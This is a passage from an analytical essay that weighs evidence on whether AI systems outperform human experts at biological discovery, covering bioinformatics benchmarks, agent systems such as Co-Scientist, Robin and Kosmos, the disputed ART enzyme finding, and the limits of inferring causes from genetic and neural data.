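A closer test of the argument for AI dominance would give both AI systems and human experts the measurements themselves. *Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes such a test by Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. Specialists wrote 99 questions about real biological datasets. One type of question involves comparing gene expression in altered and unaltered cells to identify which gene the experimenters switched off. Another involves identifying which DNA samples came from a person's mother and father. Claude could install software and download reference data, and the human experts also used algorithms and databases.

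Up to five experts attempted each question in Anthropic's bioinformatics benchmark. At least one expert solved each of 76 questions, and none solved the other 23. The strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 82.6% on the 76 questions and 29.6% on the 23, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*.

The second figure is impressive, but it comes from questions selected because people had failed them. This favors the model, just as selecting questions the model had failed would favor people. Across all 99 questions, Mythos Preview's scores work out to an average of about 70 correct answers per run, compared with 76 for the panel.

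That comparison in turn favours the panel, because it had several chances at each question. If each expert had an independent 25% chance of solving each question, a panel of five would solve about 76% of them. A typical expert may have done far worse than Mythos Preview. Anthropic says current models perform on par with experts, but does not give an average score for an individual expert in its text.

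Claude was also less reliable on the hardest questions. Each model attempted every question five times. When Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, solved a question at least once, it solved it at least four times in 86% of cases if the panel had also solved it, but in only 44% if the panel had not. A scientist who doesn't know the answer can't easily use a model that finds it once in five attempts. The Decoder adds that a larger or different panel might have solved some of the 23 questions.

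Another test used unpublished measurements. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, gives people a small set of RNA sequences with measurements of how well each one works. Test-takers must build a model from the data, predict how well other sequences work and design better ones. According to *Dyno Therapeutics*, a profile of the company, 57 leading candidates in the American job market for machine learning in biology have taken the test since 2018.

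OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reports that the best of ten submissions from its life sciences model ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts on prediction and around the 84th percentile on design.

The model's scores are for the best of its ten attempts. If ten people drawn at random from the same group each made a submission, the best of the ten would on average rank at about the 91st percentile (10/11). The model did only slightly better than that on prediction, and worse on design. Ten attempts by one model probably vary less than the work of ten people, so its typical attempt could still be very good. OpenAI gives no percentile for a typical attempt, which would be the fairest figure to compare with one person's score.

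The results are more striking in protein design, a neighbouring field. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude can design proteins that attach to a chosen target as well as leading human experts, or better. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts* reports that 40% of Mythos Preview's designs worked against one target, compared with 3.7% of human designs in a competition. Claude's best design also beat the winning entry. But Claude was running existing design programs, and in one version of the test it used up to 2,500 hours on high-end chips per target. The competitors may have had much less computing power.

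### Experts working with AI

BrainBench also provides some evidence on whether people still add anything to AI. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* combined the judgments of experts and language models on the 100 pairs that GPT-4 had written. Luo and colleagues note that the combination did better than either alone. Ross King had claimed only that a human with AI beats a human without it, but here the combination also beat AI alone.

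A less accurate partner can still help because people and models find different pairs difficult. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time when it is unsure, and a person is right 80% of the time when confident. Following the person in those cases raises the overall score, even if the model is better on average. However, the researchers chose these 100 pairs because the gap between people and models was smaller on them. With a large enough gap, a person's advice may add nothing, as in modern chess.

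Hospitals have begun to pair experts with AI. In OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026), experts used one of the company's models to re-examine 376 cases that earlier analysis had not solved, and found leads for 18 diagnoses. Some of these might have turned up without the model, because geneticists keep discovering new links between genes and diseases, which can make old cases solvable.

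*Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) followed 11 clinical genomics professionals who used the AI system ClinGeX in their ordinary work for a month. They fully or partly adopted its conclusions in 94.8% of 96 tasks, and reported saving more than 15 minutes on 77.3% of the difficult ones. They were experienced and chose their own tasks, so the system was evidently useful to them, though their adopting its conclusions doesn't show that the conclusions were correct.

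### Missing comparisons

The most important missing trial would compare experts using their normal software with an AI system on new data, with the same time and budget for both and an independent judge. Both sides had tools in BioMysteryBench, but its developer ran the test and the questions had known answers. Dyno's data were new, but some of the human scores could be eight years old, and the tools for this work have improved greatly since then.

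In genetics, nobody appears to have compared DeepRare with clinical geneticists who have the patient's exome and Exomiser. Models built to read genetic data directly, such as AlphaGenome, also do not appear to have been tested in a trial. A sensible trial would give the model to half of a group of geneticists, leave the other half with older software, and count how many disease-causing variants each half identified correctly.

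Neuroscience has even less evidence from raw data. *EurekaBench* (2026) includes a task in which an AI agent builds models of human brain recordings and tests them on new stories. Giving the same recordings to neuroscientists would show whether the agent builds better models than they do.

None of these contests let either side choose what to study. To test how well each side chooses, researchers would have to give a team of scientists and an AI system equal budgets for experiments, then see whose results other laboratories could confirm and build on. The test could take several years, and the AI system would probably be out of date before it ended.

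## Would the strongest system be trained on biological data or on text?

Most of the AI systems that have outscored human experts in these fields learned mainly from text. But people who argue that AI will dominate assume that the strongest system will learn from a field's measurements. Others expect general-purpose models to make most of the discoveries by reading papers, writing analysis code and running specialized models such as AlphaGenome when needed. Developers use the term "agent" for a language model that plans and carries out a series of such steps.

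### The case for each

A research project involves much more than reading data. Someone has to choose a question, find out what others have tried, notice that two samples have the wrong labels and decide what to test next. A model trained only on DNA letters can do none of this. In Fortune (2026), Jonah Cool of Anthropic praises AlphaFold but says his company instead aims to build AI into scientists' daily work across the whole research process. A general-purpose model also becomes more useful whenever someone improves a specialized one, because it can run the new version.

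Claude's protein designs show how well this can work. According to Enterprise DNA (2026), 354 of the 1,320 it produced (27%) attached to their intended targets in laboratory tests. The usual rate is 10–15%. Fourteen of the 15 targets had at least one working design, although eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* mentions weak results against an artificial protein called BBF-14. Claude decided how to run existing design software, but it did not have to work out for itself how proteins fold.

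The case for training on measurements begins with the differences between DNA and language. Orvieto (2026), in *Are Current AI Systems Unlocking Knowledge Discovery in Genomics?*, argues that scientists should stop borrowing designs from text. Engineers invented the transformer for language, and most of the genome looks nothing like edited prose. Much of the DNA that doesn't code for proteins is not understood, so a language model also has little text about it to learn from. Orvieto's laboratory designs networks for very long sequences, but he admits that its designs have brought only minor improvements on DNA so far. His essay argues more convincingly that present models fall short than that a new design will succeed.

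Another argument for direct training is that tools throw information away. Information theory has an exact version of this. If a tool computes its output from some raw data, then

I(answer; tool output) ≤ I(answer; raw data)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose 1% of the cells in a tissue sample quadruple their use of a gene. A tool that reports the average across the sample will show a rise of only 3%, which noise could easily hide, while a model trained on the individual cells could learn to spot the change.

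This limit applies only if the agent can use no other tool. An agent that has the raw data can write another program, or even train a neural network. One AI system has already written a program that beat nearly all earlier methods at forecasting activity in a zebrafish's brain. A language model that does this has in effect built a data-native AI, so the two approaches overlap. A system trained directly on the data might still find patterns that no human or AI would have thought to write a program for.

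### Co-Scientist

Google's Co-Scientist is a team of agents built on the company's Gemini language model. A scientist types in a research goal, and some agents search the literature and propose hypotheses while others criticize them. The hypotheses then compete in a tournament, with an agent judging which is better. The system gives each hypothesis an Elo rating, like a chess player's, and keeps revising the best ones.

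In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) asked Co-Scientist to find existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Oncologists picked five of its 30 leading suggestions, and three inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer, and gave the system no expert feedback. Experts chose three drugs from the resulting list, and one, KIRA6, inhibited leukaemia cells.

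KIRA6 is less promising than that sounds. It reached half its maximum effect at 10 nanomolar in the most sensitive leukaemia line, compared with 180 nanomolar in non-leukaemic control cells. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so the drug would do more damage to the control cells than to those two lines.

Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, used Co-Scientist to look for drugs against liver fibrosis, or scarring of the liver. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* reports that two of the three types of drug it recommended reduced scarring in laboratory tests. Google DeepMind (2026) adds that Peltz tested two drugs he had picked himself from the fibrosis literature, and neither helped. Two drugs are too few to show that the system chooses better than he does.

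In all, 6 of the 11 suggestions worked in these three tests. That seems a high rate, but many drugs slow the growth of cells in a dish at some dose, so it would help to know how many drugs picked at random from the same list would have passed. Experts also helped choose what to test, so some of the credit for the hits belongs to them.

In another evaluation, experts ranked proposals from Co-Scientist and three ordinary language models on 11 research goals. Gottweis and colleagues report that the experts preferred Co-Scientist, which had an average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. The preference was slight, since random ranking would average 2.5, and the other models are now old.

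The system did better on a question about bacteria. A research group had unpublished results showing how certain mobile pieces of DNA, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance, spread between species. Co-Scientist was given a little background, and after two days its leading hypothesis matched the group's explanation that the DNA can use the tails of many different viruses to enter new hosts. But the group had supplied the question and already knew that it had an interesting answer.

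### Robin

Robin, from the non-profit FutureHouse, also analyses the results of experiments. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave the system the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. After reviewing 151 papers, Robin proposed ten possible mechanisms and settled on helping cells at the back of the eye to swallow and clear debris. It then reviewed about 400 more papers and suggested 30 drugs.

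People tested five of these drugs on cells and gave Robin the data. One of them, Y-27632, increased the uptake of debris, so Robin proposed a follow-up experiment on gene expression and suggested more drugs. Ripasudil, which is already approved in Japan to treat glaucoma, was the best of the ten tested in the next round.

The clearest sign of Robin's error rate is its analysis of the ripasudil data, which found that the drug increased uptake 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. Both analyses indicate that the drug works, but Robin's increase of 650% is nearly nine times the human figure of 75%. This kind of analysis requires choosing which cells to count, and the results can differ between runs. Robin can therefore repeat an analysis ten times and look for a consensus, but that won't correct a mistake that most of the runs share.

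Robin's first successful suggestion also drew heavily on one paper in its literature search, which had already shown that Y-27632 helped such cells clear debris. Other researchers had proposed the same class of drugs for a different form of macular degeneration. The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that Robin's developers do not consider the suggestion a "move-37" moment, a reference to a startling move by DeepMind's AlphaGo against a Go champion. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) calls Robin's and Co-Scientist's hypotheses largely straightforward, in that they propose a drug for a disease.

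A later suggestion may be more original. Ghareeb (2026), in *Robin*, reports that the system proposed KL001, an experimental drug that acts on cells' daily rhythm. As far as the developers know, nobody had suggested treating the disease that way. The drug has never been used in people, so any benefit to patients is a long way off.

### Kosmos

Several of Robin's developers later built Kosmos at Edison Scientific, a company. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a broad goal, and its agents spend up to 12 hours analysing the data, searching the literature and deciding what to look at next. They share their results through a common record, which helps the system keep working towards the goal over about 200 tasks.

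*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) presents seven findings, three of which reproduced earlier work by people. In one case, the Kosmos system analysed chemical measurements from the brains of mice whose bodies had cooled into a protective, sleep-like state. It concluded that the brain cells were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA, as the original researchers had in a then-unpublished manuscript. Nine of its 15 leading chemicals matched theirs. Kosmos also tried to rule out the possibility that the cells were making these building blocks from scratch, but the data were insufficient because they recorded amounts at one moment, not rates of production.

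Experts checked Kosmos mainly by repeating its analyses or looking for support in the literature, rather than running new experiments. They examined 102 statements from three reports and found 79.4% accurate. Statements based on data analysis were right 85.5% of the time and those based on papers 82.1%, but statements that combined the two were right only 57.9% of the time. The last figure represents 11 of 19 statements, so the exact rate is uncertain. Still, Kosmos was weakest at this kind of interpretation, where a scientist would most want help. If a conclusion depends on three statements, each with an independent 79.4% chance of being right, all three will be right only about half the time.

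Mitchener and colleagues also estimate that one run of Kosmos does about four months of expert work. They assume reading a paper takes 15 minutes and an analysis takes two hours. An average run covers 1,500 papers and 166 analyses, which comes to 707 hours, or 4.1 months at 174 hours a month. Scientists who collaborated on the project estimated about six months. The four-month figure measures how much work Kosmos does, but a good scientist might reach the same finding after reading 50 well-chosen papers.

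### BixBench

BixBench tests how well agents analyse biological data. FutureHouse and its collaborators took 205 questions from real studies, on subjects such as gene expression and the evolution of species. An agent receives the data files, writes and runs its own code, and gives a written answer. Another language model then compares that answer with an expert's (*Rethinking the AI Scientist*, 2026).

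Scores have risen quickly since the test appeared in 2025. The DeepAutonomy Team's *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) lists several earlier systems that scored between 30.0% and 42.4%. More recent agents built on general-purpose models score about 70–73%, and OpenAI's life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, scores about 75%. The team's own system, Bioinfoysis, scored 82.4% in September 2026. The team ran that test itself and took the other scores from different developers' reports, so small differences between scores mean little.

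Bioinfoysis runs on Kimi K2.6, a general-purpose model, and adds a planner, a memory and 78 written procedures for common analyses. It has learned no biology from raw measurements. With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, it scored 79.0%, but only 42.4% when all the procedures were removed. Another agent using GPT-5.4 scored 73.2% without those procedures, so part of the drop probably occurred because the rest of Bioinfoysis was designed to rely on them.

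The DeepAutonomy Team also found that some official answers depend on choices not stated in the question, such as which samples to exclude. A sensible analysis can therefore be marked wrong, and a system that scored 100% would probably have learned the choices the test writers usually make.

*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) is a harder successor in which agents must repeat most of the analysis in 20 published studies, starting from raw data. The best of 13 models, GPT 5.6 Sol, reproduced 48% of the results closely enough to preserve their main biological meaning. The average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43. Models did especially badly on neuroscience and on large datasets. Their average score was 0.36 on tasks with less than 100 gigabytes of data and 0.10 on larger ones. The images behind the MICrONS map of a mouse's visual cortex take up about 20,000 times that threshold.

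Many of the worst attempts failed because the agent stopped early or kept retrying something that didn't work. Reading biological data better would not fix either problem, and newer models may well make these mistakes less often. But Koch and colleagues told the agents what to investigate and which methods to use, so even a perfect score would show only that an agent can carry out someone else's plan.

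### Joining the two

Some models combine language with measurements. Researchers at Yale University and Google released one called C2S-Scale in 2025. It turns a cell into a sentence by listing the names of the cell's genes from highest to lowest expression. Geneformer also reads ranked lists of genes, but C2S-Scale starts from a language model already trained on ordinary text, which includes a good deal about what those genes do.

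The researchers used C2S-Scale to look for drugs that would make tumours more visible to the immune system. Cells display fragments of their proteins on their surface, and immune cells inspect these fragments for signs of disease. The model predicted that a drug called silmitasertib would increase this display, but only where there was already a low level of interferon, a chemical alarm signal. In laboratory tests on human cells, the drug did little by itself but increased the display when combined with a low dose of interferon.

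A prediction that a drug will work only under one condition is harder to get right by luck than a prediction that it will work. But one correct prediction doesn't show how often the model is wrong or what it gained from text. Researchers could measure what text added by training the same network on the same cells without starting from a language model, then comparing the two versions' predictions.

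BioReason, also from 2025, connects a DNA model such as Evo 2 to a language model. The DNA model converts a sequence into lists of numbers, and an added layer translates these into the form in which the language model receives words. Given a DNA sequence and a written question, the combined system can explain step by step how a variant might cause a disease. This partly answers the objection that tools throw information away, because the language model receives the DNA model's detailed description of the sequence instead of a single score. The BioReason paper reports that the combination predicted diseases better than either part alone. However, the main test used disease pathways that a public database already describes, and the language model may have read about them.

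### Who discovered the enzyme system?

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system. The company's biologists had asked it to search a huge DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and picked 20 for a closer look. Anthropic says an expert would have needed weeks or months.

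One AI agent noticed a row of short, repeated pieces of DNA in viruses that infect bacteria. The row sits beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase and the gene for an unknown protein, a layout that resembles that of the bacterial defence system from which scientists developed CRISPR. Anthropic named the new system ART. Human scientists did the laboratory experiments, and nobody yet knows what ART does.

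Outside scientists were interested but cautious. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota said in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the preliminary results did not demonstrate gene editing or explain exactly what was happening. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that earlier research had identified the enzyme, as Anthropic acknowledged. The company claimed that its new findings were the repeated DNA beside the enzyme and the idea that the two form a system.

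Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published their work. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that, by his account, he first found the enzymes in 2022 and his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year ago, using data from the same 2022 experiment that Claude later found.

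Mestre had also used Anthropic's models for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared the group's key findings with Claude in the process. He told The New York Times that he worried Anthropic had used this information to train later models (article republished in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. No public evidence contradicts these statements.

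If both accounts are true, Claude and the Copenhagen group found the same thing independently, and the group found it first. Scientists normally credit whoever publishes first, partly because a publication proves what its authors knew and when. That rule would favour Anthropic, but it doesn't settle whether Claude worked out the answer unaided. Colleagues can ask two people who made the same discovery whether they ever talked, but outsiders can't easily check whether a commercial AI model had already seen the result, because they can't inspect its training data.

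Anthropic could strengthen its claim by publishing the exact instructions and the agents' complete records, which would show how much guidance the agents had. The company could also repeat the search several times with a model whose training ended before Mestre shared his findings. If that model also picked out ART, his conversations could not explain the result. For future discoveries, scientists could give a third party a dated, sealed description of their unpublished work before discussing it with an AI system.

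Mestre's group apparently found ART first, so the search is weak evidence that AI would dominate discovery, although the group had AI help with some of its work. The search is still good evidence of AI's speed. It also shows that a model trained mainly on text can detect a meaningful pattern in raw DNA, though repeated sequences are among the easier patterns to find and ordinary programs have searched for them for years.

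### What would show an advantage for direct training?

The most useful system today is probably a general-purpose model that runs data-native ones, with a scientist checking its interpretations. General-purpose models can draw on the literature, write working code and choose next steps, and these abilities account for most of what Co-Scientist, Robin and Kosmos have achieved. Data-native models add predictions about DNA and cells that no paper describes. For example, a language model can't look up how a variant that no one has studied affects splicing, but it can run AlphaGenome to predict the effect.

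Researchers could test whether training a language model directly on biological data adds something that tool use cannot match by comparing two versions of the same model. They would train one further on raw measurements, such as DNA sequences paired with gene expression. They would give the other the same measurements as files, along with the best specialized models and permission to train its own. Both would have the same total computing budget and would predict the results of experiments that no laboratory had yet done.

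If the directly trained version beat a language model that has no tools, that would show very little, since AlphaGenome can already do that on many questions about DNA. If it beat an agent with tools, but lost its lead once someone gave the agent a better program, the problem would have been the old program. A lasting lead on many kinds of question would be much stronger evidence, particularly if the agent had plenty of time with the raw data and still missed the patterns that the directly trained version was using.

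## Does finding patterns reveal causes?

The argument for AI dominance also depends on the assumption that finding patterns in biological data produces discoveries. An association between a genetic variant and a disease is a kind of discovery. But preventing or treating the disease requires knowing what causes it, and some datasets don't contain enough information for any person or program to determine that.

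### Two variants that always occur together

Suppose everyone in a study carries either both variant A and variant B or neither, and carriers weigh 2 kg more on average than non-carriers. Perhaps A adds 2 kg and B does nothing, or B adds 2 kg and A does nothing, or each adds 1 kg. All three explanations predict the same weight for every person in the study, so even a better algorithm couldn't determine from this data which one is correct.

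In most real datasets, a few people carry one variant without the other. If A is the real cause, the data will typically favour A over B by a factor of about

exp(N × v × (1 − r²) / 2)

N is the number of people, v is the share of the variation in weight that A explains, and r is the correlation between the two variants. With 40,000 people, a v of 1% and an r² of 0.99, the factor is about 7, which is useful but not decisive. If v is only 0.01%, the factor drops to 1.02, which is too small to be useful. If r² is exactly 1, the factor is 1 however many people take part, so Chris Anderson's claim that correlation is sufficient given enough data fails in this case.

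Information from outside the dataset can help researchers tell whether A or B is the cause. In another population, some people may carry A without B, and researchers can check whether they are heavier. A is also more likely to be the cause if it lies in DNA that is active in fat cells and B lies in DNA that seems to be inactive everywhere. The most direct method is to change A alone in living cells and see what happens.

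AI can supply some of the biological knowledge. AlphaGenome was trained on laboratory measurements that are not part of any study of body weight, so it can rank one variant above others even when the study's data can't separate them. Brandes (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Genetics*, lists several other programs for narrowing down the results of genome-wide studies. He also writes that investigating mutations "requires more than finding statistical correlations; it requires reasoning".

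### From an association to a mechanism

Researchers found the strongest common genetic influence on obesity while searching for diabetes genes. Frayling, Timpson and colleagues (2007), in *A Common Variant in the FTO Gene Is Associated with Body Mass*, compared 1,924 British people who had type 2 diabetes with 2,938 others. Variants in the FTO gene were associated with diabetes, apparently because they affected body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. The researchers found the same association with BMI in 13 groups totalling 38,759 people. The 16% of adults with two copies of the risk variant weighed about 3 kg more than people with none, and had 1.67 times the odds of obesity.

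Frayling and colleagues could not say which variant was responsible. The one they tracked was highly correlated with 45 others across 47,000 letters of DNA. None of them had an obvious effect, and nobody knew what the FTO gene did.

Researchers suspected FTO, especially after experiments showed that mice without the gene were protected from obesity. Others proposed different genes that act in the brain, pancreas or immune system. In 2014 Marcelo Nobrega's team at the University of Chicago reported that the obesity-associated DNA was in contact with a distant gene called IRX3. Mice without IRX3 weighed 25–30% less than usual. Nobrega said in The Scientist's *Another Obesity-Associated Gene* that earlier researchers "were looking at the wrong gene".

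Claussnitzer, Dankel and colleagues (2015), in *FTO Obesity Variant Circuitry and Adipocyte Browning in Humans*, then tried to find the DNA letter responsible. They started with 89 common variants that Europeans usually inherit together. Maps of DNA activity in 127 cell types showed an unusually long enhancer at this location in cells that develop into fat cells. The enhancer's risk version was 2.4 times as active as the other.

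Eight genes were close enough to the enhancer in the folded DNA for it to control them. Two of them, IRX3 and IRX5, were more active in immature fat cells from people with the risk version. This difference did not show up in whole fat tissue, where immature cells are a small minority, so a model trained only on whole-tissue data could not have found it.

To choose among the variants, Claussnitzer and colleagues scored how well evolution had conserved the pattern of DNA around each one. The variant rs1421085, whose risk version has a C instead of a T, scored highest. In published data from several populations, people always inherited this variant together with the one most strongly associated with BMI, so comparing those populations would not have separated their effects.

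Editing the DNA showed cause and effect, which the comparison could not. When the researchers changed the T to a C in cells from a person without the risk version, the activity of IRX3 and IRX5 doubled, and changing it back reversed the effect. In cells from a patient with the risk version, changing the C to a T increased heat production sevenfold. The proposed explanation is that a protein called ARID5B normally attaches to the T version and restrains the enhancer. With a C there, ARID5B can't attach, and IRX3 and IRX5 become too active early in the cells' development. More of the cells then become white fat cells, which store energy, and fewer become beige ones, which burn it as heat.

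Parts of this account are still disputed. *IRX3 Promotes the Browning of White Adipocytes and Its Rare Variants* (2017) reports that IRX3 encourages cells to burn energy, the opposite of what Claussnitzer and colleagues found. *IRX3 controls a SUMOylation-dependent differentiation switch in adipocyte precursor cells* (2025) reports that the risk variant raises IRX3 only briefly, early in a fat cell's development, so the timing of an experiment may affect its result. *Human abdominal subcutaneous-derived active beige adipocytes carrying FTO rs1421085 obesity-risk alleles* (2023) supports the original account, because beige cells with the risk version produced less heat. But it also cites evidence that carriers eat more, which a change in fat cells does not obviously explain. The brain may also be involved, since *Irx3 and Irx5* (2021) links both genes to the formation of neurons in the hypothalamus,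 a region that helps control appetite.

AI could speed up parts of such an investigation today. A model like AlphaGenome could rank the 89 variants in minutes. It might have trouble connecting them to IRX3, though, because the gene is about 500,000 letters away and the model is weak at distances over 100,000 letters. Researchers would still need to edit the cells. Claussnitzer and colleagues note that 80% of the regions found by genome-wide studies contain no variant that alters a protein, so most associations leave geneticists with a similar puzzle.

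### Using a pattern before anyone can explain it

The FTO variant was useful long before anyone proposed how it worked. Heavier people have diabetes more often, but they also differ from other people in diet, exercise and income, so the correlation alone doesn't show that weight causes diabetes. Mendelian randomization tests such claims using genetic variants. A parent with one risk copy and one ordinary copy is equally likely to pass on either, so chance makes some people slightly heavier from childhood, much as a coin toss assigns patients in a clinical trial.

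The simplest version of the method divides one effect by another:

effect of BMI on diabetes = (effect of variant on diabetes) / (effect of variant on BMI)

In the data of Frayling and colleagues, each risk copy raised BMI by about 0.4 and multiplied the odds of diabetes by 1.15 in the confirmation samples. Dividing the natural logarithm of 1.15 by 0.4 gives 0.35, which converts back to about 1.42, so each extra unit of BMI would raise the odds of diabetes by about 42%. This is a rough estimate, since the uncertainty in the 1.15 alone gives a range of 24% to 68%.

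The method makes three assumptions. The variant must be associated with BMI, which is easy to check. It must not be associated with other influences on diabetes, such as ancestry, which is why Frayling and colleagues studied only white Europeans and looked for regional differences. Finally, the variant must affect diabetes only through BMI. Researchers cannot fully prove this with any dataset, because the variant could act by a route nobody has measured, or a neighbouring variant could affect diabetes separately.

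In this case the evidence is encouraging, because the association with diabetes nearly vanished once Frayling and colleagues adjusted for BMI. But if the variant changes how fat cells burn energy, it might also affect blood sugar directly. Researchers who know the mechanism can better judge that risk, so explaining a pattern can make it more useful.

### Do genetic patterns lead to drugs?

Drug development provides a larger test of whether unexplained patterns are useful. Only about 10% of drug programmes that enter human trials end in approval. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, examined 13,022 pairings of a target gene and a disease that had reached trials. They counted a pairing as genetically supported if variants in or near the gene were associated with the same disease or a very similar one, and calculated

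relative success = (success rate with genetic support) / (success rate without it)

Drug programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from the first human trials to the market as those without it. If 10% of programmes without genetic support succeeded, about 26% of those with it would.

This is good evidence that genetic associations contain information about causes, even when nobody has worked out the mechanism. Small effects were about as informative as large ones, but the ratio rose as researchers became more confident about which gene was responsible. It was 3.7 for genes that cause inherited diseases on their own. Genome-wide studies may be a weaker guide partly because the responsible gene is less certain.

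The figure of 2.6 is itself a correlation. Companies might have put more money or skill into diseases that geneticists had also studied heavily. Minikel and colleagues partly address this by looking only at genes that companies had already shown they could target. Among these, a drug had 82% higher odds of reaching a later stage for diseases with genetic support than for those without. But most of the genetic evidence appeared after the drug programmes had begun. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* (2023) warns that this makes it unclear how much choosing targets by genetics would improve success. It also describes the most famous success, the cholesterol drug target PCSK9, as an outlier. *ct-validation* (2026) notes that the 2.6 estimate is hard to reproduce because it relies on proprietary data, and offers open software for similar analyses.

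Improving a drug's chances is also different from picking a good target out of a long list. Before 2020, genome-wide studies had linked 217 genes to type 2 diabetes. Minikel and colleagues found that only one of these genes was the target of a marketed diabetes drug and had no supporting evidence from an inherited disease. Later studies added 645 genes, two of which met the same criteria. Of the 19 genes known to cause inherited forms of diabetes or related conditions, 4 were targets of marketed diabetes drugs. An AI system that found another thousand associations would therefore give drug developers many more candidates to sort through, but perhaps only a handful of targets.

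### A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

In the example of the two variants, the data lacked the answer. Neuroscientists may instead have data that contain the answer but methods that don't extract it. Kording (2011), in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, expected that as instruments improved, neuroscience would eventually be limited by interpreting data rather than obtaining it. Six years later, he and Eric Jonas tested neuroscientists' methods on a system that engineers understood completely.

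*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Hobbyists had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how all its 3,510 transistors were connected, much as researchers map a brain. The simulation recorded the state of every transistor and wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes per second. The chip's three "behaviours" were starting up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

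A good account of the processor would describe how it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers from small stores called registers to a circuit that adds them. Electrical engineering students routinely learn this. Jonas and Kording applied several standard neuroscience methods to the processor to see how close the results would come to such an account.

They began by removing transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of brain damage. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games from starting. The remaining 385 mattered for only one or two games. These transistors perform basic operations, such as addition, that happened to be needed for one game and not another, but a careless researcher might conclude that the chip contains transistors specific to Donkey Kong.

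Neuroscientists also look for neurons whose activity depends on what an animal sees. Some of the chip's transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording examined was directly involved in setting brightness.

Another method, Granger causality, tests whether one region's past activity improves predictions of another region's activity, beyond what the second region's own past provides. Despite the method's name, better prediction does not prove influence. The method correctly indicated that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip holds results. But it missed the influence in the other direction during one game, and during another it wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

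Combining the activity of all the transistors into a few main patterns worked somewhat better. Some patterns matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These are real parts of the design, but someone who didn't already know what they were for would have learned little from them about how the chip computes.

### Would better AI have succeeded?

A computer program might well have worked out how the processor operates, since the wiring diagram was complete enough to run the games. An engineer can group transistors into logic gates, gates into adders and registers, and so on up to the whole processor. Nothing in the experiment suggests that a program couldn't learn to do the same. Particular methods failed on perfect data, which is a strong reason to doubt that data alone will be enough, but it doesn't show that every method would fail.

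Jonas and Kording acknowledge that they used the methods naively and that their tests had weaknesses. Starting a game involves many kinds of computation at once. If the chip had instead repeated one simple sum, removing transistors could have revealed which ones did the adding. The three games also used only a narrow range of the chip's abilities.

A more basic objection is that brains differ too much from microprocessors for the comparison to hold. Neurons are noisy, far slower than transistors, and connected to many more neighbours, and they evolved instead of being designed. A method that fails on the chip might work better on a brain. Jonas and Kording agree that generalizing from the chip calls for caution, but they see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains. Their position is reasonable because the chip was easier to study in most respects. It had one type of transistor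 and no randomness, and the researchers could alter it however they liked.

They also suggest using processors to test new methods, which would be a good way to test AI. The 6502 would no longer be suitable, because its manuals are probably in language models' training data. Someone could instead design an unfamiliar chip, give an AI agent a simulation of it and let the agent run its own experiments. If the agent could explain which instruction would fail when a given transistor broke, and suggest a repair, it would have understood the chip in a way that engineers would recognize.

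The roundworm *C. elegans* shows why success on a chip would not guarantee success on a nervous system. The adult hermaphrodite has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a nearly complete map of their connections since 1986. The map has guided decades of experiments, but nobody has worked out from the map alone how the nervous system produces the worm's behaviour. Engineers can simulate a chip from its wiring because they know exactly what a transistor does. The worm's wiring does not show whether one neuron excites or inhibits another, or how strongly. Better analysis of the map would therefore not be enough, and researchers also need to measure and disturb the living neurons.

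### Looking inside a trained model

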